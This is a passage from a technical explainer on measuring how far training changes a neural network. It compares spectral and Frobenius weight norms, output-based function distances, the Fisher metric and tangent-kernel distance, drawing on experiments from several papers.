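
The first update replaced the layer's response to h, but someone reading only the Frobenius column would probably conclude that the matrix hardly moved in any of the three cases. The random update has the same Frobenius norm as the first but changes the features only 1/64 as much.

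The Frobenius norm does distinguish the first two updates, which differ by a factor of 64 in either norm. But the relative change in Frobenius norm that can replace the features depends on the network's width. It is 12.5 percent at width 64 and 1.6 percent at width 4,096. In the spectral norm, a change of about 100 percent can replace the features at any width. Yang and colleagues note that whether the weights of a wide network move negligibly depends on how we measure the change.

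### Two ways to scale a wide network

Yang and colleagues turned this into a rule for training wide networks. In a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the spectral norms of the initial matrix and of its updates should both stay in a fixed proportion to

√(n_out / n_in)

as the network gets wider. Both norms then stay at about the same level for square hidden matrices, and the features and their changes keep entries of order one. Yang and colleagues count this as feature learning. They note that it is necessary for any reasonable definition of the term, but it doesn't guarantee that the new features are meaningful.

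The rule reproduces maximal-update scaling, which researchers had derived with much more complex mathematics. The alternative, neural-tangent scaling, comes from Jacot and colleagues' work on the tangent kernel. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the hidden matrix is initialized the same way under both scalings, but the learning rates and the size of the output weights differ.

At width 4,096, the output weights start 64 times larger under neural-tangent scaling than under maximal-update scaling, so the gradient reaching the hidden matrix is also 64 times larger. But the hidden layer's learning rate is 4,096 times smaller, so the hidden matrix takes steps 64 times shorter at the start of training. This factor grows as the square root of the width. Shrinking the output and adjusting the learning rate turns neural-tangent scaling into maximal-update scaling, which fits Chizat and colleagues'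 finding that the scale of the output can determine whether training is lazy.

To compare the recipes, Yang and colleagues trained networks with three weight matrices to tell airplanes from cars, using 200 CIFAR-10 images. The hidden layers ranged from 16 to 4,096 neurons. They trained each network for 10,000 steps on all the images, reaching a training loss near zero, and then compared it with its initial version. The relative change in the features is the average length of the change in the second hidden layer's response, divided by the length of its initial response. The alignment of the output matrix is how much it stretches the vectors it receives, as a fraction of the most it could stretch any vector.

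| Quantity after training | Maximal-update scaling | Neural-tangent scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in the features | roughly constant | falls as 1/√n |
| Relative spectral change in the hidden matrix | roughly constant | falls as 1/√n |
| Alignment of the output matrix | of order one | falls as 1/√n |
| Relative Frobenius change in the hidden matrix, as the theory predicts | falls as 1/√n | falls as 1/n |

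A quantity that falls as 1/√n shrinks by a factor of 16 between widths 16 and 4,096. Under neural-tangent scaling, the relative spectral change and the change in the features both shrank as width grew. Under maximal-update scaling, both held steady while the relative Frobenius change kept falling. A researcher who tracked only the Frobenius norm would have concluded that the wider maximal-update networks were becoming lazy, even though their features changed as much as those of the narrow ones.

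The predicted rates also imply that two networks can have about the same relative Frobenius change even though their features change by different amounts. Ignoring constant factors, this change is 1/64 for both a maximal-update network of width 4,096 and a neural-tangent network of width 64, but the features of the neural-tangent network change only about an eighth as much.

This is good evidence that the spectral norm tracks changes in features better than the Frobenius norm does, at least in small networks. The theory strictly applies only when the number of steps is small compared with the width. None of these runs met that condition, and Yang and colleagues were surprised by how closely the results followed the theory. The task was very easy, though, and they measured the features on the training images.

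A large change in the features suggests that training left its initial tangent space, which still leaves open how many candidates it chose among.

### Where the two norms agree

The Frobenius norm fails mainly for large hidden matrices. A matrix with a single row or column has rank one, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. The output layer of the airplane-and-car network is such a matrix, because it produces one number. If the input or output has a fixed size larger than one, the two norms can differ, but the gap stops growing once the hidden layer is much wider than that size.

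The remaining gap can still be large in practice. A random input matrix that connects the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 4,096 neurons has a stable rank of about 880, so a rank-one update with the same spectral norm would have only about 3 percent of its Frobenius norm. Many language models have output matrices with tens of thousands of rows and thousands of columns, so we can't assume that the two norms give similar relative changes there either.

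### What the spectral norm leaves out

The spectral norm measures an update's largest possible effect on a vector of a given length, but the effect on the vectors the layer receives can be much smaller. In the 4,096 by 4,096 example, the rank-one update changes the features by about 1 for a vector aligned with it, but by about 0.016 for a vector in a random direction. Perfect alignment is guaranteed only when a gradient descent step uses a single training example, and only for that example's vector.

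For another vector h′ entering the layer, the update −η · b hᵀ changes the output by −η · b · (h·h′), so its effect depends on how much h and h′ overlap. Vectors that have passed through a ReLU often overlap substantially because their entries are never negative. For example, two long lists of independent random numbers from a bell curve are almost perpendicular, but after a ReLU the cosine of the angle between them is 1/π, or about 0.32. A rank-one update aligned with one of the resulting vectors therefore has about a third of its full effect on the other.

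The spectral norm also doesn't measure how many directions an update affects. A rank-one matrix and an orthogonal matrix can both have a spectral norm of 1. Used as an update, the orthogonal matrix changes the output for every input vector by an amount equal to that vector's length, while the rank-one matrix has no effect on vectors perpendicular to a single direction. In the example, the Frobenius norm is 1 for the rank-one matrix and 64 for the orthogonal one.

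Dividing by the norm of the initial matrix makes the result depend on the scale of each neuron. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons that each receive a different input through a weight of 1. If training doubles the second neuron's weight, the relative spectral change is 100 percent. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 before training and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change the function the network computes, and doubling the second neuron's weight still has the same effect. But the spectral norm of the initial matrix is now 100, so the relative spectral change is only 1 percent. The relative Frobenius change falls from 71 percent to 1 percent.

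This matters less when we compare ordinary random initializations, where neurons in the same layer start at similar scales, but it makes the measure less reliable for networks whose neurons have grown to very different scales.

### Updates and inputs in larger models

Language models have much larger matrices than Yang and colleagues' networks, so it isn't obvious that the updates to these matrices also act in a few directions. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, measured the vectors that enter the layers of a small GPT-style language model. Throughout training, the vectors inside the feed-forward blocks had a stable rank far below the maximum of 3,072. Most of their total size therefore lay in relatively few directions, which makes an update built from some examples more likely to affect others.

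The gradients had a less simple structure. Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured how evenly a gradient's strength spreads across directions with what they call the nuclear rank:

nuclear rank = (sum of the singular values)² / (sum of their squares)

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The nuclear rank of the gradients could be large during training, which at first seems to conflict with the low stable ranks that Yang and colleagues describe.

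A matrix can have both a low stable rank and a high nuclear rank, though. If it has one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, its stable rank is 2 and its nuclear rank is about 60, because the nuclear rank gives much more weight to the many weak directions. So the evidence is consistent with a few directions dominating an update, but it suggests that treating updates as exactly rank one leaves out a good deal. Davis and Drusvyatskiy also argue that the weak directions are useful. When the gradient's nuclear rank is larger than the stable rank of the layer's inputs, an update that strengthens the weak directions has a better guarantee of reducing the loss than an ordinary gradient step.

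Muon makes this kind of update by setting all the non-zero singular values to the same size, as Xie and colleagues describe. If the gradient has full rank, a Muon step with a spectral norm of 0.01 on the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 0.64. Both norms are 1 percent of the orthogonal starting matrix's, so the mismatch between them disappears. The step also changes the layer's response to every input by 1 percent. Whether updates concentrate in a few directions therefore depends partly on the optimizer.

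Xie and colleagues provide some evidence that the spectral norm is the right unit for controlling large models. They trained language models with up to 8 billion weights while fixing the spectral norm of each hidden matrix and limiting that of its updates. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the internal signals stayed at a steady size, while some signals under AdamW grew to about 100 times the size they had under the spectral methods. The best learning rate stayed about the same as they widened the model from 70 million to 1.8 billion weights, whereas it drifted under Muon, which limits only the updates. These results concern the stability of training and don't measure how well the updates line up with the inputs or how much the network's function changes.

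Training may also undermine the assumption that the starting matrix spreads its strength over many directions. *MSign* (2026) derives that when a layer's inputs and gradients both concentrate along the matrix's strongest directions, gradient descent strengthens those directions most and the stable rank of the matrix falls. The derivation assumes this alignment. If it holds during pretraining, fine-tuning starts from a matrix whose strength is concentrated in fewer directions. Suppose a pretrained matrix stretches one direction by 10 and all the others by 1. An update of spectral norm 1 is a relative spectral change of only 10 percent, but it can double or cancel the layer's response along one of the weaker directions.

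## The case for measuring distance between functions

All the weight-based measures discussed so far need a correction for rescaling, neuron order, growing norms or the direction of an update. Most of these corrections are meant to recover how much the function changed. We can measure that directly by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

The argument for measuring distance between functions is that training searches over functions. Apart from weight decay, the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs count as the same candidate. Comparing outputs also meets two of the requirements for a better measure. The distance is zero when a ReLU neuron is rescaled from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01), and large when a super weight in a language model is set to zero.

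### Three ways to compare outputs

The L2 distance between two networks f and g is the root mean square difference between their outputs:

L2(f, g) = √( average over inputs x of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² )

For networks that output probabilities, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the networks give class c the probabilities p_c and q_c, the divergence on one input is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

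and we again average over inputs. The rate of disagreement is simpler. It is the share of inputs for which the two networks' most likely classes differ.

Suppose networks A and B classify three photographs as "cat" or "dog".

| Photograph | A's probability of "cat" | B's probability of "cat" | Squared difference | KL(A ‖ B) | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.072 | 0.181 | yes |
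| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.020 | 0.020 | no |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Average | | | 0.031 | 0.067 | 1 in 3 differ |

The L2 distance is the square root of 0.031, or about 0.18. The first photograph accounts for most of the L2 distance and most of the KL divergence, although both networks classify it as "cat". The disagreement comes entirely from the second photograph, on which both networks are nearly undecided. The three measures can therefore rank pairs of networks differently.

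KL also depends on the order of the networks. KL(B ‖ A) is 0.150, more than twice KL(A ‖ B), because B gives "dog" a 20 percent chance on the first photograph and A gives it only 1 percent.

### Following one network through training

Benjamin and colleagues compared the L2 distance between functions with the Euclidean distance between weights while training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They measured both distances between successive updates, between successive epochs, and from initialization.

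The ratio of function distance to weight distance fell during training, so a weight change of a given length altered the function most in the early epochs. The ratio levelled off around epoch 60, at about the same time as the test error. The weights and the function both kept changing from epoch to epoch after that.

For most of training, the two distances between epochs were negatively correlated, meaning that the function tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved farther. Anyone who used weight movement to find the epochs with the most learning would therefore tend to pick the wrong ones.

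Distance from initialization in weight space had a clean, positive relationship with distance from initialization in function space, although the slope changed during training. This is the best result for Euclidean distance in the experiment, because distance from initialization is what people usually measure. But both distances tend to grow during a run, so they would be positively related even if neither were a good guide to the other. People also use Euclidean distance to compare different runs, which is a harder test. When the team removed batch normalization and weight decay, the weights moved farther at all three scales, and the ratio of the two distances changed.

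A few hundred examples were usually enough to estimate the L2 distance between functions to within a few percent, although the distance between epochs needed nearly 1,000. A researcher who has both networks and some suitable data therefore has little practical reason to use weight distance instead.

Benjamin and colleagues also trained three networks from different random initializations on 5,000 of the images. In weight space, the networks started far apart and moved farther apart. In function space, they started at almost the same point, followed nearly the same path early in training, and separated only later. All three learned the training images perfectly and classified about half of the test images correctly.

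### Many networks on nearly the same path

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) looked for this shared path on a much larger scale in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, size, optimizer, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random initialization. The architectures included fully connected networks, several convolutional designs and a transformer for images. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, collecting around 150,000 snapshots in total.

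They described each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes on all 50,000 training images. Nine of the ten probabilities are free on each image, so a snapshot is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space. Networks of any architecture fit in this space, whereas weight distance isn't defined between networks of different shapes.

With many images, the Hellinger distance barely distinguishes between pairs of networks that differ a little and pairs that differ more. The overlap between two networks' probabilities for one image is Σ_c √(p_c · q_c), which equals 1 if the probabilities are identical. The Hellinger distance multiplies the overlaps for all the images together and subtracts the product from 1. Suppose one pair of networks has an overlap of 0.99 on each of 1,000 images, and another pair has an overlap of 0.95. The product is 0.00004 for the first pair and even closer to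 zero for the second, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1 for both. Mao and colleagues instead used the Bhattacharyya distance, which averages the negative logarithm of the overlap over the images. It is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.051 for the second.

They then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved the distances between all the snapshots. Three dimensions accounted for 76 percent of the structure in those distances and 50 dimensions for 98 percent, by a measure similar to explained variance. Networks with different initializations followed very similar paths. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimizer and batch size. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but made more progress per update.

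Some of this similarity is unavoidable. Most networks start by giving every class about the same probability, and every successful run ends near the correct labels, so the paths start and end at nearly the same predictions on the training images. But the networks could have taken many different routes between those endpoints, and none took the shortest one, along which every image improves at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. Even networks they had first trained on random labels, which therefore started from very different predictions, soon joined the common path.

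The weights had no such simple structure. When the team pooled runs of one configuration from different initializations, the share of weight variation explained by a few dimensions fell in proportion to the number of initializations. So each new run seems to explore a new part of weight space, even though it mostly repeats the earlier runs in function space.

Mao and colleagues conclude that typical training may explore a much smaller set of functions than the networks can express. They attribute this to the structure of ordinary datasets and to the common starting point.

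### Independent networks still disagree

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, seem to have found the opposite. They also trained image classifiers from different random initializations, and concluded that the runs "explore entirely different modes", meaning different functions. Snapshots from a single run gave similar predictions, but the final networks from independent runs disagreed much more often.

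We need to know how much disagreement to expect before we can interpret this. Suppose two networks have accuracies a and b on a task with C classes, and they make their mistakes independently. They then disagree if exactly one of them is right, or if both are wrong in different ways:

expected disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b) · (C − 2)/(C − 1)

With ten classes, two networks that are each 90 percent accurate would disagree on 19 percent of images, and two that are each 64 percent accurate would disagree on 58 percent. The weaker pair disagrees three times as often because it makes more mistakes. Fort and colleagues therefore divided disagreement by the error rate, which gives 1.9 and 1.6 for these two pairs.

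Their independently trained networks disagreed less than this formula predicts, so they shared some of their mistakes. But they were more diverse than the networks the team made by altering one trained network, for example by moving its weights in random directions. Many of the altered networks were quite far from the original in weight space but gave similar predictions.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different scales and mostly different data. Mao and colleagues' map covers all of training, from the untrained network to the trained one. A network that guesses at random among ten classes disagrees with a 90 percent accurate network on 90 percent of images. A disagreement of 19 percent between two trained networks is small by comparison, so a map on that scale will place them close together.

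The main map also uses training images, on which nearly all the finished networks give the correct answer, so their predictions differ little. Fort and colleagues measured disagreement on images the networks had not trained on. When Mao and colleagues made a map from test images, three dimensions accounted for only 63 percent of the structure, and the paths of different architectures were easier to tell apart, but networks with the same architecture still made similar predictions.

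The pictures in the two papers exaggerate the contrast. Fort and colleagues drew some of their maps with t-SNE, which preserves distances between close neighbours but distorts large ones, so small differences between runs can look like wide gaps. Mao and colleagues used a method that preserves large distances, and a picture of its first three dimensions can hide small differences between finished networks. Fort and colleagues' disagreement rates don't depend on any map, so they are the better evidence that training can reach different functions.

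The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still uses Fort and colleagues' finding to explain why averaging the predictions of several networks works well. It describes the solutions as separated by high-loss barriers, but reordering the neurons can remove many such barriers between wide networks. The networks' predictions still differ afterward, because reordering doesn't change them. Fort and colleagues also built curved low-loss paths between independent solutions and found that the predictions changed along the way even though the loss hardly did.

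Together, the experiments suggest that networks learn most of a task in a similar way and differ in how they handle cases the training data don't determine. The experiments don't show how many functions training could have reached, or how likely each one was.

### Resetting one layer at a time

If weight distance measured changes in the function well, resetting a layer to its initial weights should do the most damage in the layers that moved farthest. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested this by resetting one layer of a trained network at a time, leaving the others unchanged and not retraining.

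In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer badly damaged the predictions, while resetting any one of the later layers had almost no effect on test error. Layers that cause such damage when reset are called "critical", and those that don't are called "ambient". The distance a layer had moved had no obvious correlation with the damage, whether measured as Euclidean distance per weight or as the largest change in any single weight.

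When Zhang and colleagues gave any one of the ambient layers new random weights, accuracy fell to chance. The rest of the network evidently relied on the particular random weights that layer had started with.

Euclidean distance predicted the damage from a reset better in larger networks. In VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, the layers that could be reset safely had also moved the shortest Euclidean distance. The largest change to any single weight was misleading in the same network, because it was large in the top layers, which tolerated a reset. In ResNet50, critical layers had moved slightly farther than the others, but the pattern became unclear when training used batch normalization and weight decay. So a layer's Euclidean distance sometimes predicts the damage from a reset, but not reliably enough to replace the reset test.

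Test error is a coarse measure of how much the function changed. In ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, resetting one residual block (a group of layers) raised the error from 8.54 percent to 8.74 percent, averaged over the blocks included in the comparison. More than 0.2 percent of the answers may have changed, because a reset can correct some mistakes while causing others. The rate of disagreement with the original network would have shown how many answers changed.

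We also can't find the change in a network's function by measuring each layer's contribution separately and adding them. Resetting all the ambient layers together usually damaged the network, although Zhang and colleagues could reset about half of the layers at once if they chose them carefully.

### The Fisher metric

For very small weight changes, there is an exact rule for converting movement in the weights into KL divergence. Let p(y | θ) be the probability that a network with weights θ gives to class y on some input, and let Δ be a small change in the weights. To second order,

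log p(y | θ + Δ) ≈ log p(y | θ) + Δ · ∇log p(y | θ) + ½ Δᵀ ∇²log p(y | θ) Δ

The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is the average of log p(y | θ) − log p(y | θ + Δ), with y drawn from the old predictions. To second order in Δ, the subtraction leaves one term with the gradient and one with the second derivatives.

The gradient term averages to zero. Since p·∇log p = ∇p, its average is Δ · Σ_y ∇p(y | θ), and the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero:

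Σ_y p · ∇log p = 0

Differentiating this equation once more gives

Σ_y p · ∇²log p = −Σ_y p · ∇log p (∇log p)ᵀ

The sum on the right, without its minus sign and averaged over inputs, is the Fisher information matrix F. Substituting it into the expansion gives

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

The quantity ΔᵀFΔ is the squared length of the weight change in the Fisher metric, and it would equal the squared Euclidean distance if F were the identity matrix. F stretches the directions that affect the predictions and shrinks those that don't, so a small movement between rescaled copies of a network has zero Fisher length to this order.

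The neuron a·ReLU(wx) shows both the value of this approximation and its limits. Take x = 1 and w > 0, so the output is z = aw, and let the probability of "cat" be 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At w = a = 1 this probability is 0.73, and the Fisher estimate of the KL divergence is

½ · 0.73 · 0.27 · (Δw + Δa)²

| New weights (w, a) | Euclidean distance | Fisher estimate of KL | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.0039 | 0.0042 |
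| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| (3, −1) | 2.83 | 0 | 1.66 |

The first two moves have the same Euclidean length, but the first changes the predictions hundreds of times as much as the second. The Fisher estimate correctly distinguishes them, but it fails completely on the third move, which lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.73 to 0.05.

### Where the Fisher metric fails

The third estimate is wrong because the two weights multiply each other. The output changes by

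Δz = Δw + Δa + Δw·Δa

and the Fisher estimate uses only the first two terms. They cancel in this case, while the product Δw·Δa is −4. Deep networks multiply weights from many layers, so there are many more such products for the estimate to miss.

*Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps these products. Its method, LAFTR, multiplies the weights exactly and replaces only the activation functions with straight-line approximations. For a ReLU neuron, LAFTR assumes that an input switches the neuron on in the new network if and only if it did so in the old one. The neuron in the table stays on for x = 1, so LAFTR gives the correct output of −3 for the third move. It makes an error if the neuron switches off. For example, if w changes from 1 to −1 and a stays at 1, the true output is 0, but LAFTR gives −1.

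Dhawan and colleagues compared estimates of function distance with the true distance for networks trained on CIFAR-100 tasks. LAFTR ranked the distances more accurately than the linearized model did, and its advantage grew with the number of layers. We would expect this if products of weights cause most of the linearized model's error.

LAFTR was developed for continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. Penalizing changes in the network's function on the old data can reduce forgetting, but it requires keeping that data. A version of LAFTR called BGLN instead stores only summary statistics, including how often each neuron switches on. On a series of CIFAR-100 tasks, the best version of BGLN without stored examples reached an average accuracy of 77.8 percent. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that keeps only the diagonal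 of the Fisher matrix, reached 71.6 percent.

Ignoring the products of weights doesn't explain all of that gap. With stored examples, penalties based on the linearized model reached 77.6 percent, close to LAFTR's 78.3 percent. Using only the diagonal may therefore have hurt the older method more. Someone who has the data can measure how far training moved a function by running both networks, without an approximation.

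### Objections to comparing outputs

The most serious objection is that the measured distance depends on which inputs we choose, so two networks can seem close on one set of inputs and far apart on another. In one of Fort and colleagues' tests, networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Predictions from independent runs differed by 0.384 on average (by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence), compared with 0.153 for snapshots from a single run. The gap between these two averages was wider than on ordinary test images.

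A defender can reply that this dependence on the choice of inputs is at least visible. We can state the inputs, try several sets and report all the results. Weight distance needs no such choice, but only because it doesn't measure how the weight changes affect the network's output on any input.

Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the average distance between functions, but this estimate can miss changes on rare inputs. Suppose training changes a network's answer on one input in 100,000 and on no others. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has only about a 1 percent chance of including an affected input, and even a perfect measurement would give a disagreement rate of just 0.00001. If the rare cases matter, we have to look for them deliberately.

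Another objection is that networks with the same outputs can use different internal mechanisms. One network might recognize ships by their hulls and another by the water around them, and they would agree on almost every photograph of a ship at sea. A photograph of a ship in dry dock could distinguish them, so this is partly the problem of choosing inputs again. If no input distinguishes the networks, they compute the same function and count as one candidate in a search over functions.

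But networks that compute the same function can still respond differently to further training. The neurons (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both compute ReLU(x). If each takes a step of 0.1 times the gradient of its output at x = 1, that output rises by 0.21 for the first neuron and by about 1,000 for the second. The function distance between them, which was zero before the step, is now large. To predict where training will go next, we need the gradients as well as the outputs. Some differences in how networks compute a function also show up in their hidden layers. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes comparing layers by which inputs activate their neurons.

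Finally, output probabilities saturate late in training. If a two-class network's score z for the correct class rises from 0 to 5, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993, an L2 distance of 0.70. When z rises from 5 to 10, the probability only reaches 0.99995, an L2 distance of less than 0.01. A network's scores could therefore keep changing with little effect on the L2 distance between its probabilities.

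We can compare the scores themselves, but then a network that only becomes more confident in the same answers appears to move a long way. Inputs the network hasn't learned perfectly are often better for measuring distance. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, every network with a training error below 10 percent finished within 0.02 of the correct labels on the training images, but up to 0.58 away on test images, so the finished networks could differ much more on the test images.

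## The case for measuring change in the tangent kernel

The tangent kernel summarizes the network's gradients, which a comparison of outputs leaves out. The case for measuring the kernel is that training is local exactly when the kernel stays fixed, because the initialization then determines how the function can change.

With squared loss and very small steps, the output on any input x changes at the rate

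df(x)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ. The error on each example pulls on the output at x with strength K(x, xᵢ). If K never changes, the initial outputs, the kernel and the targets determine the whole course of training. Liu and colleagues proved that the kernel is the same at every setting of the weights if and only if the output is linear in the weights.

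A fixed kernel can still allow many outcomes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the kernel matrix on the training set is positive definite, the weights can move to correct any pattern of training errors. The kernel determines how fast training corrects each pattern and how outputs on other inputs change.

### Kernel distance

To compare the kernels K and K′ at two points in training, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, calculated both on the same inputs and took one minus their cosine similarity:

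kernel distance = 1 − (Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ · K′ᵢⱼ) / (‖K‖_F · ‖K′‖_F)

The two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a 2 by 2 tangent kernel matrix on the inputs 1 and −1. At x = 1 only the first neuron is active, and the output's derivatives with respect to that neuron's two weights are both 1, so K(1, 1) = 1 + 1 = 2. The second neuron gives K(−1, −1) = 2 in the same way. No weight affects both outputs, so K(1, −1) = 0, and the kernel matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2).

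Suppose training triples the output at x = 1. Under gradient flow, the first neuron's two weights both grow in size from 1 to √3, and the matrix becomes (6, 0) and (0, 2). The kernel distance is

1 − (2·6 + 2·2) / (√8 · √40) = 1 − 16/17.89 = 0.11

If both outputs triple, the matrix's rows become (6, 0) and (0, 6), and the distance is zero. The measure ignores the kernel's overall size because doubling a fixed kernel has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

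Small kernel distances are easy to underestimate because the distance grows with the square of the angle between the two matrices. An angle of 0.1 radians gives a distance of 0.005, and an angle of 0.2 radians gives 0.02.

### How fast the kernel changes

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly at first, then slowed within the first few epochs to a low, steady speed of change. They found similar results with several other convolutional networks. The slowdown also happened with a constant learning rate, so cuts in the learning rate don't explain it.

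They also copied the network at different epochs and trained two copies on different random batches. A high error barrier separated the final networks when they made the copies at the start of training, but the barrier almost disappeared when they waited two or three epochs. The kernel was therefore changing fastest while the order of the data could still affect which basin the network reached. Copies made later still learned somewhat different functions, but they ended closer together.

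To find out when the kernel becomes useful, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally until a chosen epoch, linearized it around its current weights, and then trained only the linearized model. Linearizing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from linearizing at initialization. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs matched the error of the full network trained for 200 epochs.

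Some of this improvement doesn't come from the kernel. The linearized model starts from the network's current outputs, so one taken at epoch 90 is already fairly accurate before it is trained. Fort and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which the ordinary network continued from the same weights at the same very low learning rate. It did better than the linearized model only if both started from weights saved in the first few epochs. After that, a fixed kernel described training at the very low learning rate well, but not training at the usual rate.

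### Kernels need more data than networks

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, removed the head start by discarding the network's current output and keeping only its gradients. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel.) Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. They measured how quickly test error fell as the number of training examples n grew, fitting the curve

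error ∝ n^(−β)

| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Kernel of the same network at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage over the infinite-width kernel when Vyas and colleagues changed the width from 64 to 16 or 1,024, varied the learning rate within the usual range, or removed momentum. In a test with a fixed number of examples, widening the network improved its performance at first, then worsened it towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

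Their best evidence for using the kernel as a measure comes from the kernel at the end of training. When they fitted this kernel to the network's training examples, it performed about as well as the network. The change in the kernel therefore seems to account for the network's advantage over its initial kernel. Kernels taken from networks trained on more examples also performed better, with no plateau up to about a million examples.

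Vyas and colleagues also disputed the idea that the kernel learns quickly for a few epochs and then enters a slower phase. Suppose a kernel's test error is 40 percent after 1 epoch, 20 percent after 10 and 10 percent after 100. The error drops sharply and then levels off on an ordinary graph, but it falls in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The kernels they measured barely improved for the first half epoch. After that, the error fell in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes until the network got fewer than 5 percent of its training examples wrong.

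Vyas and colleagues' measurements of kernel performance weaken the claim that useful kernel learning is mostly over after a few epochs. They don't contradict Fort and colleagues' measurements of how fast the kernel changes, because a kernel can change slowly and still become steadily more useful.

### Transformers

The measurements on transformers are less thorough. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel on ten training inputs during one 800-epoch training run of an image transformer. The kernel's difference from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs, and the matrix looked almost the same from epoch 219 onward. This is weak evidence, and a kernel that settles during training may still have moved far from where it started.

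*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes when language models are fine-tuned but stays very similar to the initial kernel by cosine similarity. The paper infers that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already had. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when a sufficiently wide pretrained transformer is fine-tuned. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep fine-tuning close to linear.

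High cosine similarity is weaker evidence of a fixed kernel than it sounds. When w rises from 1 to 3 in the neuron v·tanh(wx), with v = 1, the linearized model is far off at x = 1, but the kernel distance on the inputs 1 and 2 is only 0.004. The entries of each kernel matrix are all positive and fairly close to one another, so the two matrices have high cosine similarity regardless of their other differences. To interpret a similarity of 0.99, we would need to know how similar the kernels of clearly different networks are on the same inputs.

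### Features can change before the outputs do

Kernel distance can reveal changes that output distance misses. Consider the small linear network

f(x) = a · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

which has to output 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for the input (0, 1). It starts with a = 0.01, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.01, so both outputs are almost zero. The table follows it under gradient flow, with each kernel matrix divided by a constant to make the shapes easier to compare.

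| Stage | Outputs | Kernel matrix, rescaled | Kernel distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 0.0001 | (1, 0), (0, 2) | 0 |
| When a reaches 0.1 | 0.010 and 0.001 | (2, 0.1), (0.1, 1) | 0.20 |
| End | 1 and 0 | (2, 0), (0, 1) | 0.20 |

When the first output has moved only 1 percent of the way to its target, the kernel has already reached its final distance from the start. By then it responds more strongly to the input that matters, and afterwards it mostly just grows. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They analysed it mathematically in linear networks and observed it in non-linear networks that started from small weights. The effect was weaker when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others.

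Conversely, kernel distance can be zero even when the function has changed completely. The model f(x) = wx has the kernel xx′ for every value of w, so moving w from 1 to −1,000 gives a kernel distance of zero. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) describes a regime in which a non-linear model's kernel also stays constant while the loss falls substantially. Kernel distance measures how far training has departed from its linearized model, rather than how much the function has changed.

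Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, goes further and argues that a frozen kernel need not restrict what a network can learn. In an infinitely wide network, every possible feature is present at initialization, so the last layer can select the useful ones by changing their weights. He proves that changes to the last layer can reproduce any small update to the earlier layers. In his view, kernel models do badly because people derive them from plain SGD instead of a better optimizer such as Adam.

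He tested this in a six-layer language model by replacing its feed-forward blocks. A standard kernel version did worse than blocks whose first matrix he had frozen, although neither could learn features. With an optimizer similar to Adam, the kernel version closely matched the frozen blocks. He left open whether, as the width grows, the kernel version would catch up with blocks that can learn features.

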